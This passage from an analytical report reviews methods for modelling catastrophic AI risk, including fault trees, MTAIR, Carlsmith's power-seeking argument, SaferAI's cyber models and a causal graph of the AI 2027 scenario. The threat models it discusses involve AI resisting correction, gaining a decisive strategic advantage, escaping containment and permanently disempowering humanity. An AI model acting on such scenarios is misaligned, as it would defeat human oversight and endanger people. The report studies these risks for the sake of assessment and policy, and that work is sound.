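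Errors in the input probabilities can grow when someone reasons backwards from an effect to its cause, as people do when they interpret a warning sign. In Henrion's orchard network, the weather records put the probability of cold damage in the region at 0.95, but nobody had reported any. The expert thought that damage would go unreported with probability 0.025, which lowers the probability of damage to 0.33. If the expert had said 0.1, the probability of damage would have been 0.67, so the error in the answer is more than four times the error in the input. This happens when two pieces of evidence conflict, so an analyst who expects AI incidents and sees none reported should think hard about how often incidents go unreported.

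Sensitivity analysis tests only the numbers in the graph. It can't reveal that an arrow or a node is missing.

### Should there be numbers at all?

Supporters of numerical estimates argue that words hide disagreement. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the limits that AI companies have set for their models' hacking abilities and found many undefined terms, such as "meaningful" and "significant". Two people can agree that a model gives attackers "meaningful" help even though one means 5 per cent more attacks and the other means five times as many. Murray and colleagues add that a forecast of ten times more damage will look wrong if the yearly figures don't change, whereas a forecast of a "significant" increase is hard to disprove.

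Adding numbers can also reveal a mistake in an expert's reasoning. Henrion's plant pathologist had valued a fungicide more highly than his own probabilities implied. After going through the calculation, he decided that the network was right. Nobody checked the conclusion against actual trees, but he couldn't have found the inconsistency in a diagram without numbers.

Critics reply that numbers suggest more certainty than anyone has. The 0.37 in the worked example is given to two decimal places, but all its inputs are invented. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls this problem "pseudo-quantification" and argues that it makes speculation look like evidence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may also give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure. Jackson and colleagues, who favour Bayesian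 networks, accept that data on AI cyber risks are often unavailable, that experts disagree about how severe the threats are, and that yes-or-no nodes leave out partial successes.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) accepts that experts' judgement may be the best evidence available on AI catastrophe but recommends expressing uncertainty in ways other than probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) prefers broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, to exact figures. Bands better reflect the uncertainty in a single step, but they widen quickly when steps are multiplied along a chain. If each of three steps is uncertain by a factor of ten, their product is uncertain by a factor of up to a thousand.

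The argument that probabilities can be scored is weaker for a graph than for a single forecast. The example gives one probability of strict regulation if an incident occurs and another if it doesn't. In any one country over five years, only one of those conditions will hold, so only one of the probabilities can be checked, and a single outcome can't show whether 0.7 was a better estimate than 0.5. Scoring works for events that recur in many places, such as laws passed after accidents, but hardly at all for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

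Numbers are still useful for checking whether a disagreement matters. Expert 1 puts the probability of strict regulation at 0.56 and Expert 2 puts it at 0.25. A company that would prepare for strict rules at any probability above 0.2 doesn't need to know which expert is right.

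## What have the larger AI risk graphs produced?

Researchers have mapped how AI could cause a catastrophe in graphs far larger than the previous section's three-node probability example. They usually took the structure from published arguments rather than from a panel of experts, so only some of the graphs are collaborative. Some projects produced only a diagram, while others went on to estimate yearly damage in dollars.

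### Fault trees for superintelligence

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2016), Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute mapped a single scenario in detail. In it, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software, and it does so until it is much more intelligent than humans in all respects. This superintelligence then gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and uses that advantage to cause a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum took the model's structure from existing writing on the subject.

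Their graph is mostly a fault tree, a format that engineers use for nuclear power plants. It starts with a disaster at the top and branches down into the events that could lead to it. Under an AND gate, an event happens only if everything below it happens. Under an OR gate, any one of the things below it is enough. Near the top of Barrett and Baum's tree, an AND gate joins six conditions:

- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
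- Somebody builds a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Humans fail to make the AI's goals safe.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the superintelligence from acting unsafely.

If any of these is false, this particular catastrophe doesn't happen. The lower branches are more detailed. In one, humans might try to make the goals safe by mathematical proof, by training the AI as it improves itself, or in some other way. Each approach can fail in five ways (nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else happens), and each failure can come before or during self-improvement, so this branch alone has 30 nodes.

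Barrett and Baum also added five decisions, with arrows to the events each could change. Society could set up review boards for risky research, encourage safety research, enhance human abilities, confine the AI, or use other AIs to police it. The review boards have a separate arrow to each kind of seed AI, because a board might work better against a large dedicated project than against an AI that emerged from the internet.

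The most useful part of the graph may be two gates that Barrett and Baum left undecided and labelled "AND/OR?". One of them joins the failure of safety measures built in before launch to the failure of measures taken during self-improvement. The gate is an AND if either kind of measure is enough by itself, because both must then fail before the AI's goals are unsafe. It is an OR if safety requires both kinds, because a single failure is then enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the early measures fail with probability 0.3 and the later ones independently with probability 0.5. The probability of unsafe goals is then 0.15 with an AND gate and 0.65 with an OR gate. Better estimates of the two failure probabilities wouldn't help much if the gate was wrong. Barrett and Baum name the right combination of safety measures as a key uncertainty for research, and drawing the tree forced them to be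 specific about it.

The graph includes no probabilities, which were left for later work. It also covers little politics. Arrows lead from the review boards to AI projects, but none lead to the boards, so the graph can't help anyone judge whether a government would set up the boards.

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah diagrammed the main disagreements about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, and showed how one disagreement bears on another. They were looking for "cruxes", questions on which changing your mind would also change the conclusions that depend on them. The diagram was informal and couldn't calculate anything, but it became the starting point for a much more ambitious project.

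### Modeling Transformative AI Risks

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) began publishing in 2021. It had two parts, a larger map of the hypotheses in the debate and a quantitative version filled with experts' probabilities. The sixteen listed team members included Cottier and Ross Gruetzemacher, who had earlier proposed causal maps of the paths to human-level AI. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory paid for the first year, while members from outside the laboratory worked as volunteers.

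Different members built different parts, and Daniel Eth, one of the three leaders, worked on joining the parts. The members relied on a literature review, their own understanding and comments from other researchers. MTAIR is therefore a joint graph, although most outside experts only commented on it.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report, goes through the model's main modules, each of which is a graph in itself:

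| Module | Question |
|---|---|
| Analogies and general priors | What do cases such as human evolution suggest about machine intelligence? |
| Paths to HLMI | Which technologies could produce high-level machine intelligence, and when? |
| Takeoff | How fast does AI improve after that, and does it jump ahead suddenly? |
| Learned optimisation | Does training produce systems that pursue goals of their own? |
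| Safety research | Which research programmes would make AI safer if they succeeded? |
| Failure modes | How does it all end in catastrophe? |

In one chain through the model, better hardware and other advances lead to HLMI, which then speeds up both economic growth and AI progress. That leaves people less time to notice and correct a system that misbehaves, particularly if the system resists correction. The result is "misaligned HLMI" if HLMI arrives without having been aligned in advance and nobody can correct it along the way. The project that owns the HLMI may also pull so far ahead of its rivals that it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to overcome any opposition. If governments and other institutions don't prevent this, and the project uses its advantage, the chain ends in the failure mode the team called "catastrophically misaligned HLMI".

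In this chain, fast progress makes both misalignment and a decisive advantage more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fast and slow progress are equally likely. Misalignment and a decisive advantage each have probability 0.6 if progress is fast and 0.2 if it is slow, and they are independent for a given speed. Each has an overall probability of 0.4, so multiplying separate estimates would put the chance of both at 0.16. The graph gives 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.20, a quarter more, because it includes the shared cause that the separate estimates leave out. The shared cause also means that slowing progress would reduce both dangers.

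Some modules contain small calculations. One estimates whether a leading project could take over simply by growing until it produced more than half of the world's output. This depends on the project's size when it reaches HLMI, its growth rate, and its lead over competitors. If it started with 0.1 per cent of the world economy and the rest stood still, it would have to double about ten times. That would take five years if it doubled every six months, or ten months if it doubled every month. The project's lead would have to be at least that long.

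The team treated this only as a limiting case, because people have seized power with much less. They point out that Hitler took over Germany mainly through political manipulation, and that Napoleon built his Grande Armée during his conquests, not before them. The model therefore uses a very wide range for how large an advantage is needed. That range is probably justified, but it means the careful growth calculations have little effect on the conclusion.

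Other failure modes involve no single winner. Many AI systems might pursue targets that slowly drift away from what people want, or might all fail together in a crisis. Both require misaligned AI and, most likely, a society that has come to depend on it. Competition between humans who use AI could also destroy most of what they value, even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted.

The model represents governments, laws and norms mainly as "governing systems", a node that also includes other AI systems. These systems either do or don't stop a project from gaining a decisive advantage. The node roughly corresponds to the strictness of regulation (R) in this report's five-factor example, but the model has no path from serious incidents through public concern to show how R might change. The team acknowledged that this part of the model is also too black and white, leaves out recovery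 from a temporary loss of control, and can't represent a world in which some AI systems are aligned and others aren't.

An arrow in MTAIR's diagram means that information about one node changes the probability of another, not necessarily that the first causes the second. For example, facts about human evolution may change someone's estimate of how quickly AI will improve, but they have no effect on AI. A policymaker using the diagram to decide what to change would have to work out which arrows are causal.

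### How far did the elicitation get?

The team built the model in Analytica, a commercial program that can run a graph thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from each expert's range. Anyone could view the diagrams with the free version, but editing the full model required an expensive licence. This was a drawback because the team wanted other people to substitute their own numbers.

Before asking for numbers, the team wanted to know whether experts defined their terms the same way. If two people define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differently, the average of their predicted dates for it is meaningless. People who don't already worry about learned optimisation may be unable to answer a question about it, so asking only those who can would bias the result.

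The team's solution was pile sorting, a technique from anthropology. A participant receives cards with terms from AI safety and sorts them into groups while explaining why. They can add cards, or copy a card that belongs in two groups. An interviewer asks what each term means and whether others would agree. The team would then compare the groupings to find where experts understand the field differently.

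When the team described this plan, they had tried it only among themselves and hadn't worked out how to summarise the results. They thought the map might prove more valuable than any estimates. The 2022 summary report describes the software as an initial implementation that can take in probabilities. The main aim of the quantitative half, a model containing many experts' estimates, was still only planned.

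### Carlsmith's six probabilities

MTAIR demonstrated the software on the argument in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which divides the risk into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The demonstration used a weighted combination of his argument and estimates based on general patterns, such as how often predictions of this kind come true.

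Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, that make plans, and that understand what power would do for them. All six premises concern the period up to 2070:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
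| Systems that won't seek power against human wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note putting the total above 10 per cent, without revising the individual premises. Small increases in the premises are enough to double the product, for instance raising the first five to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent.

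Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". Low estimates for every premise gave an overall probability of about 1 per cent, and high estimates gave about 40 per cent. His own central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

He also discussed how a chain of premises can mislead. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may treat related steps as more independent than they are. Since most people hesitate to give any step a very high probability, adding steps tends to push the overall probability down. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is weak support, because he already knew the first answer and was trying to be consistent.

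Multiplying the six probabilities helps two people whose totals differ by a factor of ten find out which premise they disagree about. It helps much less with choosing a policy, because halving any one of the probabilities halves the total. The best step to work on is the one that is easiest to change, and the chain doesn't show which one that is.

Carlsmith's graph has no political nodes, although he gives plenty of political reasons for his estimates. He puts the fourth premise at only 65 per cent partly because he expects smaller failures to come first and give people a chance to respond. He also mentions regulation, liability and public backlash as reasons not to use a doubtful system. The five-factor example has separate nodes for incidents, concern and regulation, with arrows from incidents to concern and from concern to regulation. Carlsmith's chain includes political responses only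 within its 40 and 65 per cent estimates, so a reader who expects a weaker response has to guess how far to raise them.

### Letting a language model draw the graph

MTAIR's method takes a team many months. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, tried to speed it up with AMTAIR, software that uses language models to turn a written argument into a Bayesian network. The language model first rewrites the argument as an indented outline, with each effect above its causes, and then adds the probabilities. In the outline for a standard teaching example, "wet grass" has "rain" and "sprinkler" beneath it, and "rain" appears again beneath "sprinkler" because the weather affects whether anybody turns the sprinkler on.

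Valentin Meyer's main test case was Carlsmith's report. He says the extraction succeeded and took minutes, where manual work had taken weeks. He also calls the extraction imperfect and its validation "preliminary", so the test shows that the software can produce such a graph, but not how often the graph is right.

The same thesis also shows why accuracy needs checking. Its chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists six premises with probabilities it attributes to Carlsmith: 80, 95, 40, 65, 50 and 65 per cent. These are not the figures in Carlsmith's report, and their product is about 6.4 per cent, not the 5 per cent the chapter gives. The first premise on the list is also about this century, whereas Carlsmith's is about the period up to 2070. The list comes from a background chapter, so it may not be what the software extracted, but anyone who relied on it would be attributing to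 Carlsmith a six-step chain he never proposed.

Multiplying the numbers and comparing the result with the original takes seconds and would have caught this mistake. This check wouldn't catch every mistake, because many sets of six numbers have the same product. A proper test would compare each node, arrow and number with a version that a person had made from the same text without seeing the software's output.

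Carlsmith's report is also close to the easiest possible case, since it lists its premises in order and gives a probability for each. The thesis names other targets, including Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like". If a text contains no probabilities, the language model has to infer them from the wording, and the text has no figures to check them against. AMTAIR could still be useful for comparing the structure of many arguments. For example, a parliamentary committee could see in an afternoon which causes twenty witnesses had mentioned. But a graph made this way combines what people wrote without any of them having agreed to the result.

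### Current risk models

Recent work has moved from one large graph of everything to narrower models of how a specific harm could come about. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a path as a hazard, an event and a consequence. In its example of a sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that the AI makes bioweapons and drones, and the consequence is human extinction. It then marks where safety measures could break the path, which in this case is mainly at the start, for example by halting development as AI approaches a dangerous ability to automate research. The format is easy to read, but a path this short mostly restates the scenario and includes no governments, companies or public between the event and human extinction.

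*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares several more detailed methods and reports on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Its criticisms are more convincing than its praise because its eleven authors include people who built the models it discusses.

One of the methods, by Wisakanto and colleagues, adapts probabilistic risk assessment to AI. Nuclear engineers developed the original in the 1970s. They broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. This works when people can list the ways a system might fail, which is difficult for an AI system that can attempt almost any task. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore start with a checklist instead of a set of familiar scenarios. Assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge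 of particular fields, what it has access to, and the areas of society it could harm. They trace paths from the system to the harm and back again, looking for dangers in both what the AI does well and what it does badly. They then produce a report card with broad bands of risk and the assumptions behind them.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has gone furthest in quantifying the risks. A team using the method of Murray and colleagues chooses representative scenarios by type of attacker, target and means of attack. It estimates the risk without AI from historical data, then estimates how much AI adds. For cyberattacks, the estimate multiplies four main factors, which are the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. To use invented figures, if 100 groups each made ten attempts a year, with a 5 per cent success rate and damage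 of 1 million dollars per success, the expected loss would be 50 million dollars a year. If AI raised each factor by 20 per cent, the loss would be about 104 million, because 1.2 to the fourth power is about 2.07.

SaferAI links the model to actual AI systems through their scores on tests of hacking ability, and asks experts how a given score would change each ingredient. The team also experiments with language models acting as the experts, which is much cheaper but relies on AI systems to judge how dangerous AI systems are. Jackson and colleagues call this circularity a significant concern, particularly as the systems become more aware of being assessed.

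In SaferAI's cyber models, AI raised the estimated risk for every type of attack, but the reasons differed in ways that weren't obvious beforehand. In some scenarios AI mainly gave attackers new abilities, while in others it let them attack more often or brought in people who previously lacked the skill. This matters for defence because limiting the number of requests per user might help against more frequent attacks but do little about new abilities. The finding depends on the experts' estimates, and nobody has yet compared it with records of actual attacks in which AI's role is known.

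In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed using a Bayesian network for a different purpose, to estimate how close an AI system is to an intolerable level of cyber risk. Crossing that threshold could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. Defences would have their own nodes, so the estimated risk could fall as protection improved. They did not present a finished model, and wrote that researchers would first have to build a robust network with a large set of variables.

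### What the workshop found missing

The workshop participants discussed why existing graphs are unreliable, rather than drawing one together. One of the main problems was how the inputs depend on each other. Most current models treat all inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Treating them as independent is the same error as in the MTAIR example above, where multiplying separate estimates gave 0.16 instead of 0.20. Modelling every relationship isn't a simple fix, because each one needs another number that nobody knows well. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that could be related, and one with ten inputs has 45.

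Another problem is that any model includes only some of the ways things could go wrong, so its estimate of the total risk is probably too low. This does little harm when comparing two safety measures within a scenario, but it is dangerous when trying to show that a system is safe. Suppose a government accepts a yearly risk of one in a thousand, and the three scenarios in a model add up to one in two thousand. The system would pass, but scenarios that nobody modelled could easily push the actual risk over the limit.

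Nobody can check the totals either, because the AI catastrophes in these models haven't happened. Workshop participants suggested checking parts of a model instead. Developers already run experiments to measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, and researchers could compare the results with the model's assumptions about that step. This seems the most promising of the workshop's ideas, though a model can pass such a test at every step and still lack an important path.

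The participants largely agreed that the field should maintain several models. Two models might produce damage estimates of $50 million and $500 million a year but the same ranking of two safety measures by how much they would help. That shared ranking may be more useful than either estimate to someone choosing between the measures, but it is reassuring only if the models are reasonably independent.

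### What could a decision-maker use?

The projects differ in who supplied the structure, who supplied the numbers, and how much of society they include:

| Graph | Who built it | Numbers | Society and politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | Two researchers | None | Review boards, support for safety research |
| MTAIR | A team of sixteen, with outside comments | A software demonstration | Competition, dependence on AI, one node for governing systems |
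| Carlsmith | One researcher | Six probabilities | Hidden inside the probabilities |
| AMTAIR | One researcher, using language models | Taken from the text | Whatever the text covers |
| Risk assessment by Wisakanto and colleagues | One team, for other assessors to apply | Broad bands | Areas of society that AI could harm |
| SaferAI's cyber models | One team, with experts for the numbers | Ranges of yearly damage | Attackers, targets and defences |

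MTAIR comes closest to a collaborative causal graph, but it lacks numbers from experts. SaferAI has numbers from several experts, but only for narrow scenarios that its own team chose. None of the six gives much space to how the public or legislators react to AI, which would matter most for Cremer and Whittlestone's concern with political systems. Jackson and colleagues deliberately limit their agenda to catastrophic cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and to some kinds of loss of control.

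Cybersecurity experts might estimate the total yearly damage more accurately than the model does if they were told what an AI system can do and asked for the figure directly, especially if they know more about the system than its test scores. The models would still be useful for working out which step of an attack to block, which a defender can't learn from a single damage figure.

Legislators have already created demand for this kind of work. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI to assess catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over a billion dollars of damage. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to carry out risk modelling. The code specifies "state of the art" methods without defining them, so it is unclear whether a path with three nodes would be enough.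 Jackson and colleagues discuss at length what is holding back the adoption of such models, but they don't describe any company or government decision that a model changed. Some workshop participants argued that developers should supply at least a basic model, which outside evaluators could then challenge or extend. The discussion also included a warning that no organisation should both provide services to developers and later audit them.

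## What does a joint graph add to informal scenario analysis?

Many attempts to think through the political effects of AI use informal scenario analysis, which describes possible futures as stories without stating every causal link or a rule for combining the links. These stories need characters who react to AI, such as a president, a rival government or a worried public, so they tend to cover the politics that the large risk graphs leave out.

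### How people write scenarios

A team doing informal scenario analysis usually starts with a question and a time period, much as the builders of a causal graph do. It lists the forces that could change the answer, chooses a few that are both important and uncertain, writes a story for each way they might turn out, and asks how its plans would fare in each story. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* describes this as reasoning forwards to possible futures and then examining them for risks. Outsiders often comment on the drafts. For example, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) put its AI scenarios through structured feedback sessions with an independent group of experts and exchanged ideas with other scenario teams.

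The best-known example is probably *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up AI research until its systems surpass humans at every task. The authors started with the period up to mid-2025 and wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. They later added a more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises.

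Writing a story makes the writer think about timing, because events have to happen in some order and characters have to make choices. In *AI 2027*, for example, Chinese spies want to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, but they may get only one chance. They can take the current model now or wait for a better one while OpenBrain's security improves. *AI 2027* also reports that writing out the whole picture made its authors notice connections they had missed, or realise that something was more or less likely than they had thought.

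People also remember stories and argue with them. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, hoped it would be concrete enough for readers to call it totally wrong and write their own. Lunt quotes him in *My AI Predictions for 2027* and does both.

### One scenario as a graph

The part of *AI 2027* set in 2026 is short enough to turn into a graph. This is one reading of it, with seven factors and ten arrows:

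| Arrow | Sign | Basis in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of OpenBrain's research → value of its weights | plus | With the weights, China could do research nearly 50 per cent faster |
| Speed of OpenBrain's research → China's lag | plus | Chinese researchers have weaker models to help them |
| Export controls → China's lag | plus | Controls leave Chinese companies short of chips |
| China's lag → centralisation | plus | Hawks persuade China's leader to merge the country's AI research |
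| China's lag → theft | plus | Intelligence agencies step up their plans |
| Value of the weights → theft | plus | The spies consider waiting for a better model |
| Value of the weights → security | plus | OpenBrain's executives start to worry about theft |
| Security → theft | minus | Better security might shut the spies out |
| Theft → China's lag | minus | China would have the better model |
| Centralisation → China's lag | minus | Nobody argues for this link |

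The last arrow, from Chinese companies pooling their chips, data and ideas to those companies moving faster, is easy to miss in the story because readers assume it. Pooling might speed them up, but merging rivals also removes the competition between them, and state control could slow everyone down. The table lists this link in its own row, so someone can dispute it directly.

In the AI 2027 scenario, China can close the gap by centralising its AI development or by stealing model weights. Gary Marcus objects in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that if any single step fails, "the entire scenario falls apart". That is true of the exact story, but if China's leader never centralised development, China could still catch up by stealing the weights.

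China's lag is also a common cause. It encourages both centralisation and theft, so an American security officer who learns of centralisation should expect more attempts at theft, even though no arrow joins the two. As in the MTAIR example, treating them as independent would underestimate the chance of facing both.

Faster research at OpenBrain increases the value of the weights and widens China's lag, both of which make theft more likely. But the higher value also leads OpenBrain to tighten security, which makes theft less likely. The net effect depends on how quickly OpenBrain does this.

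A policymaker can also use the graph to compare interventions. Better security at OpenBrain affects only the theft route, while an agreement that made China's leaders less afraid of falling behind would weaken two arrows, from the lag to centralisation and from the lag to theft. Marcus complains that *AI 2027* never considers working with China, an alternative that would change these same two arrows.

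Finally, a joint graph can show that people who reject the same forecast may be rejecting different arrows. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who contributed to the scenario's timelines research, expected superhuman coding AI later than the main authors did. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) gives their reasons as research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. On a graph, these would be three extra factors with minus arrows to the speed of progress. Marcus doubts an earlier link, from AI-generated training data to much better AI systems. He accepts that such data has helped in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but sees no way to produce it for questions such as how a war would go. A breakthrough on training data should therefore change Marcus's view a lot and FutureSearch's rather less.

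### What gets lost

The table has no dates, so it leaves out the spies' dilemma about when to steal. It has three arrows leading to theft, but it doesn't show that stealing too early would waste their only chance.

The graph also leaves out motives. In the story, China's leader wants to focus on manufacturing and distrusts software companies, and he resists the AI push until the hawks convince him that he no longer can. The graph reduces this to a plus sign between lag and centralisation. A different leader might respond to the same lag by negotiating, which would make the sign wrong.

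The graph also represents one-off events poorly. It treats theft as a quantity that can rise or fall, but in the story theft either happens once or doesn't happen, and everything afterwards depends on whether it does. Using yes-or-no nodes with dates and attaching the relevant passage to each arrow partly solves this, but a graph with a paragraph on every arrow soon becomes as hard to take in as the story.

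### Why detailed stories seem likely

In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments on what they called the conjunction fallacy. In the most famous, participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared about discrimination as a student. They then judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

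Another of their experiments is closer to scenario writing. In 1982 they asked two groups of professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though relations could also be suspended without an invasion of Poland. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

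Some critics think the Linda result shows less than it seems to. Mind Matters (2025), a news site, argues that people read the description as a story and answer with what they would expect to see, rather than treating it as a probability problem. That is a fair point about Linda, but it is less convincing about the forecasters, whose job was to estimate the chances of political events. And however participants read the question, a planner who prepares for the longer story because it sounds likelier is making a mistake.

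The political scientist Philip Tetlock found a related problem when he tried scenario exercises on experts, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). As the experts imagined detailed routes to each outcome, they raised its probability without lowering the others enough, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 per cent. One exercise was about whether Canada would break up. To invent an example, an expert might give 70 per cent to Canada staying together and 60 per cent to it breaking up. Scenarios are meant to reduce overconfidence by making people take other futures seriously, yet the open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters, inflated their probabilities the most.

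### Can a graph repeat these errors?

A Bayesian network rules out both errors. It calculates the probability of an invasion followed by a diplomatic break by multiplying, so the result can't exceed the probability of a break. The probabilities of a node's possible states must also add up to 100 per cent. A diagram without numbers rules out neither error, and a long, detailed branch may impress people just as a detailed story does.

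Adding probabilities to a graph protects only against inconsistency. If a vivid story has led an expert to put too high a probability on one step, the probabilities calculated from it will be wrong too. Graphs also invite a version of Tetlock's problem, because people can keep adding routes to the same outcome. If each route independently has a 10 per cent chance of producing the outcome, three routes give a total probability of 27 per cent and six give 47 per cent. That increase is right if the group had overlooked three real dangers, but wrong if it has split each of the three old routes in half and given each half the full 10 per cent.

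Splitting a chain has the opposite effect, as Carlsmith noted. Marcus supposes that the darker ending of *AI 2027* needs eight unlikely things to happen, gives each a 5 per cent chance, treats them as independent "for simplicity", and gets about 4 in 100 billion. But if AI systems became excellent researchers, several of the later steps would become much more likely. If the first step still has a 5 per cent chance, but each of the other seven has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the answer is about 0.04 per cent, ten million times higher. These numbers are no better founded than his, but they show that nearly all of his result comes from assuming independence, which someone drawing the graph would have had to do arrow by arrow.

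Marcus is right that each added detail makes the exact story less likely. *AI 2027* says it depicts one of many possible futures, and its authors have since stressed that 2027 was their single most likely year, with their median estimates somewhat later. But an outcome can still be likely when any one story leading to it is very unlikely, because other stories could lead there too. Only controlled tests can show whether people who work with graphs are better at distinguishing a story's probability from its outcome's probability than people who work with stories.

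### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is not purely informal, since its authors published five supplements with it, on computing power, timelines, the speed of takeoff, AI goals and security. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander says that these are what turn it from "cool story" into a contribution backed by research. They also make it unusually easy to check. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the first part of the story with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote the grading, were marking their own work, but they published the details:

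| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5 per cent |
| The leading company earns 18 billion dollars a year | OpenAI reached about 20 billion |
| Valuations of 500 billion dollars by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much as of October |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was more like 0–2 months among the top American companies |

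The assessment converts each quantitative prediction into a speed, where 1 means events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. It puts the overall speed at about 0.65 and rates most of the qualitative predictions as on pace.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, while averaging by category gives 58 to 66 per cent. The forecasters preferred categories so that computing power wouldn't dominate, which is reasonable, but they chose the method after making the predictions. One of their published graphs also contained an error. The length of coding task that AI can handle had grown at 1.04 times the pace they say their model implied, but at only 0.66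 times the pace shown in the graph.

A graph wouldn't have solved these problems, because they concern measurement, but it would have helped more with the next round of grading. In August 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace. It called the section on early 2026, about AI automating coding, "very on-point", but thought the section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", looked like a miss. The story's estimate that China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power still seemed reasonable to the group, and Chinese models were about seven months behind, close to the story's six. As far as the group could tell, though, China had not merged its AI projects.

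In the graph above, China fell behind but centralisation didn't follow. That counts against the arrow from China's lag to centralisation, or at least against its assumed speed, but not against the arrow from export controls to the lag. Recording only "a miss on China" would be much less informative. The distinction also matters for updating the scenario's forecast, which is done by measuring how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and adjusting the forecast to match. At 75 per cent of the original pace, this method has AI taking over coding at the leading company in mid-2027. Stretching the timetable makes sense if everything is late for the same reason, but less sense if one political step isn't going to happen or runs on a separate schedule, as elections do.

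Graders could also have given an arrow credit when its date was wrong. In the story, the training that teaches OpenBrain's model to code also makes it a good hacker by late 2025. FutureSearch points out that in April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that the hacking ability of its new model, Mythos Preview, had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This happened a few months later than in the story, but the link from coding to hacking looks right.

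Other cases would be hard to grade in either format. In the story, the authorities sideline or fire people with "AI safety" sympathies in 2027. In February 2026, the American defence secretary labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a federal judge blocked the decision. FutureSearch counts this as a striking parallel. In a graph, it would count as a hit for a node called "government treats safety commitments as disloyalty" but a miss for one called "safety sympathisers lose their jobs". Broad nodes are easier to hit, so somebody has to fix the wording in advance.

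*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports the same difficulty with public attention to AI, the authors' largest error by August. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, yet AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier, and they wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure. One reader commented that nobody can grade the claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes badly wrong. That problem is deeper, and drawing an arrow to a node called "aligned" wouldn't solve it.

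A graph would have made one part of the grading harder. The 65 per cent figure could be calculated only because the authors wrote down dates and quantities. If they had published only ten plus and minus signs, nobody could have measured how far the world was behind schedule.

### Rating risks one by one

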